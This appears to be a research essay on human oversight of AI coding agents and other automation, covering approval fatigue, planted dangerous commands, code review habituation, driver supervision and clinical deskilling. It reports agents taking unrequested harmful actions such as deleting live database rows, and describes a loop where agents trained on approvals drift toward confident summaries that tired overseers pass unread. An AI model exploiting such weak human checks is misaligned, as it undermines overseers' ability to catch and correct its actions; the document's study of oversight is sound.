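An interruption doesn't always mean that the user caught an error. In 32% of a large sample of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user had received enough help or wanted to do the next step personally. Judging whether watching an agent works as well as approving its actions would require knowing how many harmful actions occurred in the turns that nobody interrupted.

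The rise with experience may also partly reflect which users stay. People who distrusted the product may have left after ten sessions, while someone who reaches 750 within a few months of signing up is a heavy user who evidently likes it. The average could then rise even if no individual changed. Anthropic mentions other possible explanations, including that the default settings push newcomers towards manual approval and that experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more input.

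Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users accept 97% of approval prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. Suppose two users each review 1,000 prompts, 5 of them dangerous, and both approve 97%. One user's 30 rejections include all 5 dangerous commands. The other rejects 30 harmless commands because he would rather do things differently, and he approves all 5 dangerous ones.

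Anthropic supports its interpretation by noting that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to refuse. But the gap between 39% and 3% exaggerates the difference in attention, because people can disagree with a plan that contains nothing dangerous, and they usually have less to object to in a command that lists the files in a folder.

The 97% figure covers only the prompts that people still saw, and many users had found ways to see fewer. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

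### A planted dangerous command

To measure directly how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

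Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that reviews each action in place of the user. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published counts are enough to fill in a table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those, or about 5%. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16. The testers mostly caught commands that the software also caught, so using both checks would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

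Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this drop compares different people in sessions of different lengths and doesn't track anyone as they tired. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start. For that to explain the whole drop, careful readers would have to be less than a third as common among the late cases as among the early ones, which is possible but would be a large difference.

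The detection rate is harder to generalize to real work than the comparison with auto mode. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if an agent had deleted a database. A developer with a year's work on the machine may read approval requests more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which often makes people try harder.

Data from real sessions, where users had something to lose, help address part of this objection. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is limited because users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different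 kinds of work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

Anthropic also had reason to choose a comparison in which manual approval looks weak. It announced these results along with its decision to make auto mode, which lets the agent work longer without stopping, the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code submissions. Independent researchers could test the experiment's results by repeating it with developers working on their own code.

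Anthropic said in a 22 October update that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week. Users can still choose manual approval, and the agent goes back to asking for approval if the automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. A risk assessment written in July might have assumed that a developer approves every command. After the change, that assumption could be false for new sessions even though the developer had changed nothing.

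### Reviewers of agent-written code

Approving a command takes seconds, but reviewing finished code can take much longer, and the reviewer can test the code. In open-source projects, people review a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that needs approval from someone with authority over the project. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from June, covers 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, and 11,429 of their reviews over about seven months of 2025.

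The researchers compared each reviewer's earlier reviews with their later ones, either by splitting them in half or by dividing them into tenths:

| Measure | Comparison | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | halves | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Median time from submission to review | halves | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |
| Reviews that approved the code | first and last tenth | 27.9% | 42.4% |
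| Comments on specific lines, per review | first and last tenth | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | first and last tenth | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Reviewers varied a good deal around the averages. About half (52%) became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest didn't change.

In the reviews Yu and colleagues collected, the approval rate for agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while the rate for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. These are monthly averages across a pool of reviewers and don't track individuals, but they are evidence against reviewers becoming more lenient in general.

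Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely reason that reviewers approved more code and commented less. They reason that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would have approved more code but inspected it as closely as before, so their comments would not have fallen. Reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to be those whose comments fell most.

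Comments are a poor measure of inspection, though, because a reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong has nothing to write. Suppose reviewers leave no comments when they approve code and an average of 1.4 when they don't. As the approval rate rises from 27.9% to 42.4%, comments per review fall from 1.01 to 0.81, almost the whole observed decline, even if everyone reads as carefully as before. Reviewers surely comment on some of the code they approve, so the real effect must be smaller, but it could still account for much of the decline.

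### Deserved trust, workload or habituation?

Approvals may have risen because the agents' code improved. Developers updated all four of the main agents in the code-review data during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they can't rule this out. The pull requests stayed about the same size, but size is a poor measure of quality. Among people who reviewed several agents, approvals rose by similar amounts for three of them. This suggests that the reviewers had changed, but it would also happen if all three agents had improved together.

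According to Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. One would expect people to intervene less when a tool improves.

Reviewers' trust in agents could be deserved even though approval of human-written code is falling. One untested explanation is that agents took over the routine changes and left people with the difficult ones, which reviewers reject more often.

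Deserved trust can also justify skipping individual prompts, depending on how much damage a command could do. At $60 an hour, reading a prompt for five seconds costs about 8 cents. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous and reading catches 80% of the dangerous ones, reading is worth the cost only when a dangerous command would do more than about $1,000 of damage. A developer can sensibly approve commands without reading them when they affect a scratch folder, but not when they affect customer records. By the same reasoning, the paid testers had little to gain from reading the prompts.

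Workload alone explains less. Review delays for pull requests more than tripled, which is consistent with a growing backlog, but longer delays had almost no correlation with approval. The delays include time in the queue, so they don't measure how long reviewers spent reading. A backlog should also have led reviewers to approve more human-written code, but they approved less of it. Claude Code users are presumably as busy when they read a plan as when they read a prompt, yet they reject more than a third of the plans. Similarly, in the clinical study, the number of messages per visit mattered but the number of patients did not.

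If the drop among the testers is real, habituation is the best explanation. An agent doesn't become much more trustworthy between the fifth prompt and the fiftieth, and laboratory studies have found that people's responses to repeated warnings fade at least that quickly. Fatigue may also contribute. The results for plans are consistent with habituation too, because each plan is different and plans appear less often.

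Habituation within the session can't be the main reason testers approved the dangerous command, because about 83% of them approved it even when it came early. They may have already formed the habit using other software, not cared, or not known enough to recognise the danger. Habit and indifference make people less likely to look at the command, but changing how often prompts appear would do little for someone who reads it and doesn't understand it.

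Users who switch approval prompts off have deliberately decided that the prompts aren't worth the interruption, so habituation doesn't explain why they do it.

Habituated users should catch more dangerous commands after a night's rest, and again when the prompt's appearance changes. Neither change affects the agent's reliability, so testing for these improvements would help to separate habituation from trust. None of the studies of agents tested for either. For now, the evidence for habituation is reasonably good for rapid approval prompts but weak for code review, where better code could explain most of what the researchers saw.

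### Fewer prompts, at decisions that matter

All three explanations are reasons to ask people less often. If the trust is deserved, most prompts waste time. If people have too much to do, fewer prompts give them less to do, and if they habituate, each unnecessary prompt weakens their response to the next. The dialog-box experiment is the most direct evidence, since people who saw the box more often were less likely to notice when it changed.

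Results from clinics look encouraging but are easy to overrate, because removing irrelevant alerts can lower the override rate without making anyone more attentive. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before a hospital removed the irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. If pharmacists overrode 930 of 1,000 alerts, for example, and the hospital removed 500 that they always overrode, they would override 430 of the remaining 500, which is also 86%. Pharmacists would still benefit from 500 fewer interruptions. But a company that removes approval prompts should judge the change by counting the dangerous actions people catch, not by the approval rate.

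The timing of a prompt also matters. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. It may be better for an agent to ask for approval before it starts a large task, when the user is already thinking about what should happen. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people consider the decision at that point. But approving a plan can't replace every later prompt, because the agent may do something the plan didn't mention.

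The approval prompts that remain should look different from the ones users have learned to dismiss. *The Fog of Warnings* found that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over less to security warnings that look different or require a different response. For instance, users could have to type a live database's name to approve deleting it, but only click to approve a routine request. This will stop working if the agent asks users to type names too often.

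For code review, Yu and colleagues suggest sharing agent reviews among more people, sending some work for a second look after a long run of approvals, and showing reviewers their approval rates next to the defects found later. They did not test these ideas. The last idea seems especially useful because it would let reviewers learn whether their growing trust was justified.

Regulators, like designers, must choose whether to require a person to approve every action. Anthropic advises against such rules, arguing that they add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice, since its agents sell better with fewer interruptions, but the habituation research independently supports it. Anthropic proposes instead to keep people in a position to monitor and intervene. This approach needs its own evidence, since someone who has stopped reading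 prompts may not be watching the agent's work closely either.

Showing people fewer approval prompts can make those who read every prompt carefully less safe, even if it helps others. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 prompts, 5 of them dangerous, and a filter shows the user only 40, including 4 of the dangerous ones. A user who used to catch one dangerous command in ten would have stopped 0.5 on average. If she now catches half of those she sees, she stops 2. Her catch rate should improve because the share of dangerous prompts has risen from 0.5% to 10%, and people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. But a colleague who carefully read all 1,000 and caught 90% of the dangerous ones would have stopped 4.5 on average, and he can now stop 4 at most because the filter hides the fifth. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it called the feature arguably a regression for anyone who carefully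 approves every action by hand. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

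## What months and years of use do to attention and skill in driving and medicine

Usage records of coding agents show what people approve, but not whether they could still do the work themselves. Research on driving and medicine can measure attention and skill more directly. A camera can record where the same driver looks from week to week, and a clinic can switch off a doctor's AI tool and count what she finds without it.

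### Supervising a car that steers itself

In a car with partial automation, which engineers call Level 2, the system steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises and stays responsible. About 28% of vehicles newly registered worldwide in 2024 had it (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026, *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*). If the system doesn't brake for a stopped lorry, the driver has to see the lorry, realise the car won't stop, and brake, all within a few seconds.

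The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, ran four-week trials on real roads with driving automation systems from 2017. Over the four weeks, drivers became more likely to be distracted or to take their hands off the wheel while the automation was on. In one trial, drivers of a car with partial automation were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. Newer cars monitor their drivers differently, so the size of the change may not be the same in them.

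In a 2024 IIHS study of how people adapt to attention reminders, fourteen people drove a Tesla for a month with Autopilot, the company's partial automation system. They learned to respond to the reminders quickly, which kept the warnings from escalating, but they also fitted other activities into the time between reminders. Judged only by how quickly they responded, their supervision would have seemed to improve.

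The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas using it had hit emergency vehicles stopped on the road. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts and other measures to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 but opened another to find out whether the recall had worked. Crashes had continued in updated cars, and part of the fix was a setting that owners had to turn on and could easily turn off again. The recall alone is therefore poor evidence that reminders keep drivers attentive.

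### Five commutes and a failure

Researchers can't safely stage a failure on a real road, so Nkusi and colleagues used a driving simulator in Munich. Forty-five people drove the same 25-minute city commute five times over about two weeks. The team asked them to imagine driving home after a busy day and to make the journey as comfortable as possible. They had a tablet with videos and a quiz within reach.

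For 22 of the drivers, the system handled everything until near the end of the last drive. For the other 23, it reached an announced limit five times per drive, for example at certain left turns or in heavy rain. It then beeped and gave the driver four seconds to take over.

About 19 minutes into the last drive, the system failed without warning for both groups. The car approached a construction barrier in its own lane, with a 10 km/h speed limit sign 50 metres before it. The system responded to neither, while the display still showed it as active. At 30 km/h, the driver had 5.8 seconds between the sign and the barrier.

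| Response to the failure | No announced limits (22 drivers) | Announced limits (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Had not stepped in by the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision | 8 | 4 |
| Hit the barrier | 2 | 1 |

The human check worked for 42 of the 45 drivers (93%), but nine of those 42 had less than a second and a half to spare. The barrier was easy to see, with a crane behind it, and the check would probably have failed for more drivers if the hazard had been less obvious.

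Drivers who had met announced limits reacted faster, and Nkusi and colleagues conclude that the limits kept people's trust realistic and their supervision active. The difference in reaction times was statistically significant, but the difference in close calls (8 against 4) could easily be chance in groups this small. Drivers also weren't randomly assigned to the groups. One group took part in spring 2024 and the other in autumn, and the autumn group included more people who drove every day (35% against 14%). The autumn group also trusted the system less before its first drive, when it had not yet met any limits, so some of the later difference may have been there from the start.

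The study shows how people's looking and trust changed over the drives before the failure. Trust before each drive rose over the first few drives and then changed little. It tended to rise during a drive and slip back in the days between, and it fell after the failure. The study can't show that repeated use slowed people's reactions to the failure, because nobody experienced it on their first drive.

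Drivers looked away from the road about 20% of the time, and that share did not change significantly from drive to drive. But in the group whose system never reached a limit, individual glances away seemed to get longer up to the fourth drive. Nkusi and colleagues did not test this trend statistically. Longer glances would matter even if the total time spent looking away stayed the same, because a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres during a one-second glance and 56 metres during a four-second one. On the last drive, glances shortened again, perhaps because people expected something unusual to happen in their final session.

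### What driver monitoring measures

Older monitoring systems typically check that the driver's hands are on the wheel. For new types of car approved under UN rules, Regulation 171 requires the system to detect when the driver's eyes leave the road, which also makes hands-free driving possible.

The simulated car followed these rules and the test protocol of Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme. It warned drivers who looked away for more than five seconds at a time, or for a total of ten seconds within any thirty. Drivers could look away for up to a third of the time under the second limit, but they averaged a fifth. The monitoring may have kept the average down, as Nkusi and colleagues suspect, but every group drove with it, so the study doesn't show how much it helped.

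Five seconds is a long time to look away from the road in a city. A driver who looked away just as the car reached the speed limit sign would have had no warning until the barrier was less than a second away. Nkusi and colleagues suggest that monitoring should also count shorter glances, such as those over one second, and become stricter with drivers whose glances are getting longer, but they did not test either change.

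Stricter limits would not fully solve the problem, because a camera records where the driver's eyes point, not what she has noticed. In the detection model, gaze monitoring can raise L, the chance that the driver looks. It does much less to raise R, the chance that she recognises that the car isn't going to brake. A driver who has watched the car brake correctly many times may take longer to recognise when it won't.

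Announced limits may help with R because they remind drivers what the system can't do. They could also teach drivers to wait for the beep, a possibility Nkusi and colleagues considered beforehand. Their results suggest otherwise, but the drivers they studied had a takeover request about every five minutes. As systems improve, these requests will become rarer, and drivers will get less of this accidental practice.

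### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, when factories and power plants were handing control to computers. She observed that designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the parts that nobody knows how to automate. Operators then have to watch the automation and take over when it can't handle a situation, and they are badly placed to do either. People are poor at watching for rare events, and the computer may be making decisions too quickly or on too many variables for an operator to check.

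Taking over from automation is also difficult because operators keep their skill by using it, and the automation leaves them few chances to do so. When they have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day. Better automation makes these occasions rarer, which leaves operators less practised when one arrives. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. She also warned that the first generation of supervisors had learned the job by doing it by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience.

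An operator needs *situation awareness* as well as skill, which means noticing what is happening around her, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. A driver who looks up from her phone can have her hands on the wheel within a second, but she doesn't yet know that a cyclist has come up on her right. She can still drive as well as ever, and looking around for a few seconds will restore her awareness, but she may not have that long.

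Situation awareness can therefore disappear and return within a minute, while a skill may take months to fade and a long time to rebuild. A test in which someone suddenly takes over from a machine measures both at once, so a poor result doesn't show which was missing.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI tools that mark suspected growths on the screen raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points in a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials.

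Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors' detection rates without AI after they had begun using it. Four Polish centres had introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial in which the examination date determined whether the tool was on, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The study compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in about the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 examinations after the tool's introduction.

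| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, tool off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, tool on | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without the tool fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

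The patients in the two periods may have differed, however. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and they did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, both later rates should be lower than the first, with the rate for AI somewhat above the rate without it. The table shows this pattern, but it would also appear if the doctors had got worse and the tool made up for only part of the loss.

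Age is a particular concern because doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over but only 15% of younger ones, and the typical patient in the second period was three years younger. The adjustment only separated patients under 60 from those 60 or over, so it could miss differences within each group, such as fewer patients in their seventies. However, the later patients also included more men, who have adenomas more often, which would tend to raise the detection rate.

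The fall was also very uneven. The rate went from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a change small enough to be chance. The rate also fell furthest at the two centres where it started highest. This could be regression to the mean, since an unusually high rate over three months is partly luck, and the luck tends not to last. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility, and in a published reply to letters about the study they call the work "hypothesis-generating".

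Even if the fall is real, its cause may be reduced attention rather than lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when it is off. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when the AI was on. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built over decades, and these doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without the tool. A doctor who had stopped searching the edges of the image would get worse much faster than one who was forgetting what an adenoma looks like. Data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel might have helped to separate these explanations, but the study had none.

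The missed adenomas may also have been the less dangerous ones. The average number of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, was almost the same in both periods, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination. But those averages are based on only about 50 growths in the first period and 40 in the second, too few to rule out a modest change.

### Later studies in Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial designed to look for both learning and deskilling found neither. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Because a laboratory must confirm that a polyp is an adenoma, the researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

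| Share of examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends from about 23%, a fall, to about 31%, a rise, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one remains possible. Three of these six doctors found polyps less often than before and three more often, changes that partly cancel out in the average.

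Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days throughout the second period, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors who expect to have the tool again soon may search less carefully without it, then search properly again once it is permanently removed, so the Polish effect could be real but temporary. The Norwegian trial would also have missed a decline in finding polyps under 5 millimetres, and its less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

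*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports that in a Japanese hospital with AI in half of its examination rooms, detection in the other rooms did not decline over three years. This arrangement is closer to the Polish one, because doctors had AI for some patients and not for others during the same period. But the study covered only one hospital, and its doctors may also have improved for other reasons in that time.

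*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. A hospital has good reason to measure its own doctors' detection rates without AI, but it shouldn't treat a 6-point loss as an established effect in a risk assessment.

### When the prediction is wrong

People can also fail to catch an AI's mistakes while their own skill is intact. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for the patient from 1 to 10. Depending on the experimental condition, the AI gave a percentage risk of an emergency, highlighted relevant data among the patient's vital signs, did both, or did neither.

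Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Highlighting the relevant data next to the prediction made no significant difference, and people were still misled even when the contrary evidence was marked on the screen. Highlights alone had similar but weaker effects.

Without the AI, participants easily handled some of the cases on which it did badly. When they used it, they tended to adopt its mistakes on those cases rather than correct them. A hospital that estimated R by testing its nurses without the AI would therefore greatly overestimate how well they catch the AI's errors.

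Further analyses by Morey and colleagues suggest that participants couldn't reliably tell good predictions from bad ones, and that seeing a prediction changed how they thought about the patient. The researchers don't attribute the errors to laziness. Nearly all the participants were students. The experiment did not follow anyone over months of use, so its results cover only the first day, before any skill has had time to fade.

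### Does overseeing AI agents wear down the overseer?

The August 2026 position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Its central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the more people supervise agents, the more they lose the critical thinking, vigilance and knowledge of the work that supervision requires.

The paper presents no new data, but reviews other research to show that supervising an agent is hard and that people often do it badly. The user has to pursue her own goal while following the agent's plan, judging each step and anticipating side effects. The agent also produces material faster than she can read it. In one study the paper cites, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed the automated tests.

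The paper's claim that supervising agents causes lasting damage is an inference. Its argument is that heavy use of AI weakens critical thinking, that supervision depends on critical thinking, and that supervising agents must therefore weaken the ability to supervise them. Each step has some support, but much of it comes from other activities. One study, for example, measured weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay with AI is different from checking an agent's work, and a difference in brain activity during a task isn't a lasting loss. To test the claim directly, researchers would have to measure how many errors people catch before and after months of supervising agents, and compare them with similar people who had done other work.

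The paper addresses the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them. This is a fair reason not to count on adaptation, but it is weaker evidence that the harm will last, because someone overwhelmed by a new tool may cope well once it stops changing.

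The paper also describes a potential feedback loop. Developers may train agents on signals such as whether users approve the agent's work. A tired user approves a plan if the summary sounds confident. Training then favours confident summaries, which are easier to approve without thinking, so approvals become an even worse guide to quality. This can happen without anyone intending it. Whether it does depends on how much weight developers give to approvals. A developer could look for it by checking whether approved work contains more errors with each new version of the agent.

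### Attention, lost skill and skill never acquired

A risk assessor who finds that people are missing errors needs to know why, because a remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. A week's holiday won't bring back a skill that someone has not used for two years. Nor will more training help a reviewer who knows the work well but is in the third hour of a shift. A few comparisons can separate the main possibilities:

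| How the person performs | Likely problem | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Well when fresh, worse late in a session or when busy | Attention | Rest, less work at once, a better display |
| Well without the tool, badly when the tool is wrong | Misleading advice | Deciding before seeing the advice, practice with the tool's errors |
| Worse without the tool than a year ago, even when fresh and trying hard | Lost skill | Practice without the tool |
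| Never well without the tool | Skill not yet acquired | Training, and a different safeguard in the meantime |

The third row includes the words "trying hard" because someone who is used to the tool may do badly without it only because she has stopped making an effort. If her results recover when she knows she is being tested, she still has the skill and the problem is her everyday habits. The Polish data come from routine examinations, so we can't tell from them whether skill or effort declined, but they do show the care patients actually received, which a test might not.

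People who learn a job with the tool already in place belong in the last row until someone has tested them. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they were using the AI. Once it was removed, they did about as well as before they had ever used it, after adjusting for differences between patients. Their own skill had not measurably improved, but a manager who looked only at their results with AI would have thought it had.

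This matters most when a firm replaces its staff gradually. Say a translation agency has ten reviewers who each spent years translating by hand, and two leave every year. Their replacements have only ever corrected a machine's drafts. After five years, the agency still has ten reviewers and the same written procedure, but none of them could produce a translation alone. Breaks would not help reviewers who don't know the language well enough to spot an error.

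### Practising without the tool

The obvious remedy for fading skill is regular practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impractical. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that people regularly do their task without AI. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose scheduled periods of routine or simulated work with the tool off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. Another letter, by Levartovsky and Kopylov, recommends such sessions for trainees.

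None of these proposals includes a test of whether the practice works. Some evidence suggests that skill depends on use. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2016 aviation study as showing that too much automation had weakened pilots' manual skills. But evidence that disuse is harmful doesn't show how much practice is enough, or whether an hour a month would help.

The colonoscopy studies offer an indirect test, and their results conflict. The Polish doctors' detection seemed to fall even though they did 47% of their later examinations without AI, far more than any employer is likely to schedule. The Japanese doctors also divided their time between rooms with and without AI, but their detection did not seem to fall. If the Polish decline was real, doing nearly half of their ordinary examinations without AI was not enough to prevent it.

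Ordinary unaided work lacks the feedback that good practice provides. A doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out. If she reviewed recorded examinations in which other doctors had located every growth, she would learn straight away what she had missed. Using recordings would also avoid an objection raised in the correspondence about the Polish study, that unaided work withholds a useful tool from real patients.

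Tests with known answers can also reveal a decline sooner. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one doctor's adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4% in routine work, an auditor would need about 820 examinations from before the change and as many from after it. The Polish doctors averaged 42 each in the first three months of the study, so collecting 820 at that pace would take almost five years. So many examinations are needed because doctors found no adenoma in most patients in either period. A test set in which every recording contains a growth needs far fewer cases. However, people tend to catch more when targets are common, so the results are useful for comparing a doctor with her own earlier score, but not for estimating what she catches at work.

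An employer can test whether practice sessions work by starting with a randomly chosen half of the staff. After six months, everyone takes the same test without the tool. If the two groups do equally well, either the skill wasn't fading or the practice was too little or of the wrong kind. Comparing both groups' scores with those from before the sessions began will help to show which.

The test should have a second part in which the tool is on and some of its answers are wrong, because participants in the nursing experiment could judge many of the cases without help and still went along with the AI's mistakes. Van de Sande and colleagues also argue that staff need both the ability to do the work without AI and the judgement to use it well. Practising without the tool trains only the first of these.

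## How to put a changing human check into a risk calculation

Tests like these give an employer a detection probability for one group of people on one day. A risk calculation usually covers a year or more, so the assessor also has to decide what to assume about the days without a test.

Suppose a software team uses a coding agent that proposes 2,000 actions a month, and a developer must approve each one. Two of the 2,000 are dangerous, such as a command that would delete a live database, so the agent proposes 24 dangerous actions a year. How many of them run depends on what share the developers stop:

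| Share of dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions that run, per year | Average gap between them |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4 | 5 months |
| 17% | 19.9 | 18 days |
| 5% | 22.8 | 16 days |

The team assumes 90% in its risk assessment. The two lower rates come from a single experiment, in which Anthropic's paid testers refused roughly those shares of planted commands early in a session and after 50 or more prompts. These rates may not hold for developers working on their own code.

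If detection changes during the year, the assessor can split the year into periods and add up the results:

dangerous actions that run = n₁(1 − d₁) + n₂(1 − d₂) + …

Here n is the number of dangerous actions the agent proposes in a period, and d is the detection probability in that period. Suppose the agent proposes two dangerous actions a month, and the developers stop 90% of them in January, but that figure falls by 5 percentage points a month, to 35% in December. Nine dangerous actions would run that year. An assessor who applied January's detection rate to all twelve months would have predicted 2.4. If detection then stayed at 35%, another 15.6 would run in the second year.

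The same calculation works within a session. If the testers' rates applied to the team and half of the dangerous actions came late in a session, average detection would be 11%, and 21.4 dangerous actions would run each year. The detection rate for each part of the session has to be weighted by its share of the dangerous actions rather than its share of the hours worked. For example, an agent that writes code all morning and changes the live system at the end makes its riskiest requests when detection is probably lowest.

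### Estimating human error from base rates

When nobody has measured the detection rate, safety engineers estimate it using human reliability analysis. They start with a base rate, the probability of an error in a certain type of task under ordinary conditions. They multiply it by performance-shaping factors, which account for anything that makes errors more or less likely, such as time pressure or poor training.

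The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) comes from Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. The analyst breaks a job into steps, gives each step an error probability and combines them in a tree of possible outcomes. THERP's base rate for someone doing a routine check of another person's work with written instructions is one missed error in ten, the same 90% detection rate that the software team assumes.

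SPAR-H, a shorter method from the US nuclear regulator (the NRC), has five steps. The analyst decides whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both, rates the performance-shaping factors, multiplies the base error rate by these factors, adjusts for any dependence on earlier errors, and applies a minimum value. The base error rates are 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action.

The third method, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), dates from 1985 and suits any industry. It has nine generic types of task, each with a base rate, and a list of 38 "error-producing conditions", each with a maximum multiplier, as explained by Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*. The analyst judges what proportion of each condition's maximum effect applies. With m as the maximum multiplier and p as that proportion,

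error probability = base rate × [(m₁ − 1)p₁ + 1] × [(m₂ − 1)p₂ + 1] × …

The result can't exceed 1, so the analyst caps it there.

### A HEART estimate for the approval prompt

An analyst might class the approval of a prompt as a routine, well-practised, rapid task that takes little skill. HEART's base rate for such tasks is 0.02. She thinks three conditions apply:

| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Proportion she judges to apply | Resulting multiplier |
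|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time | 11 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| The risk seems smaller than it is | 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Boredom | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The error probability is 0.02 × 2.0 × 2.5 × 1.4 = 0.14. By this estimate, the developers stop 86% of dangerous actions and let 3.4 run each year, which is fairly close to the team's assumption.

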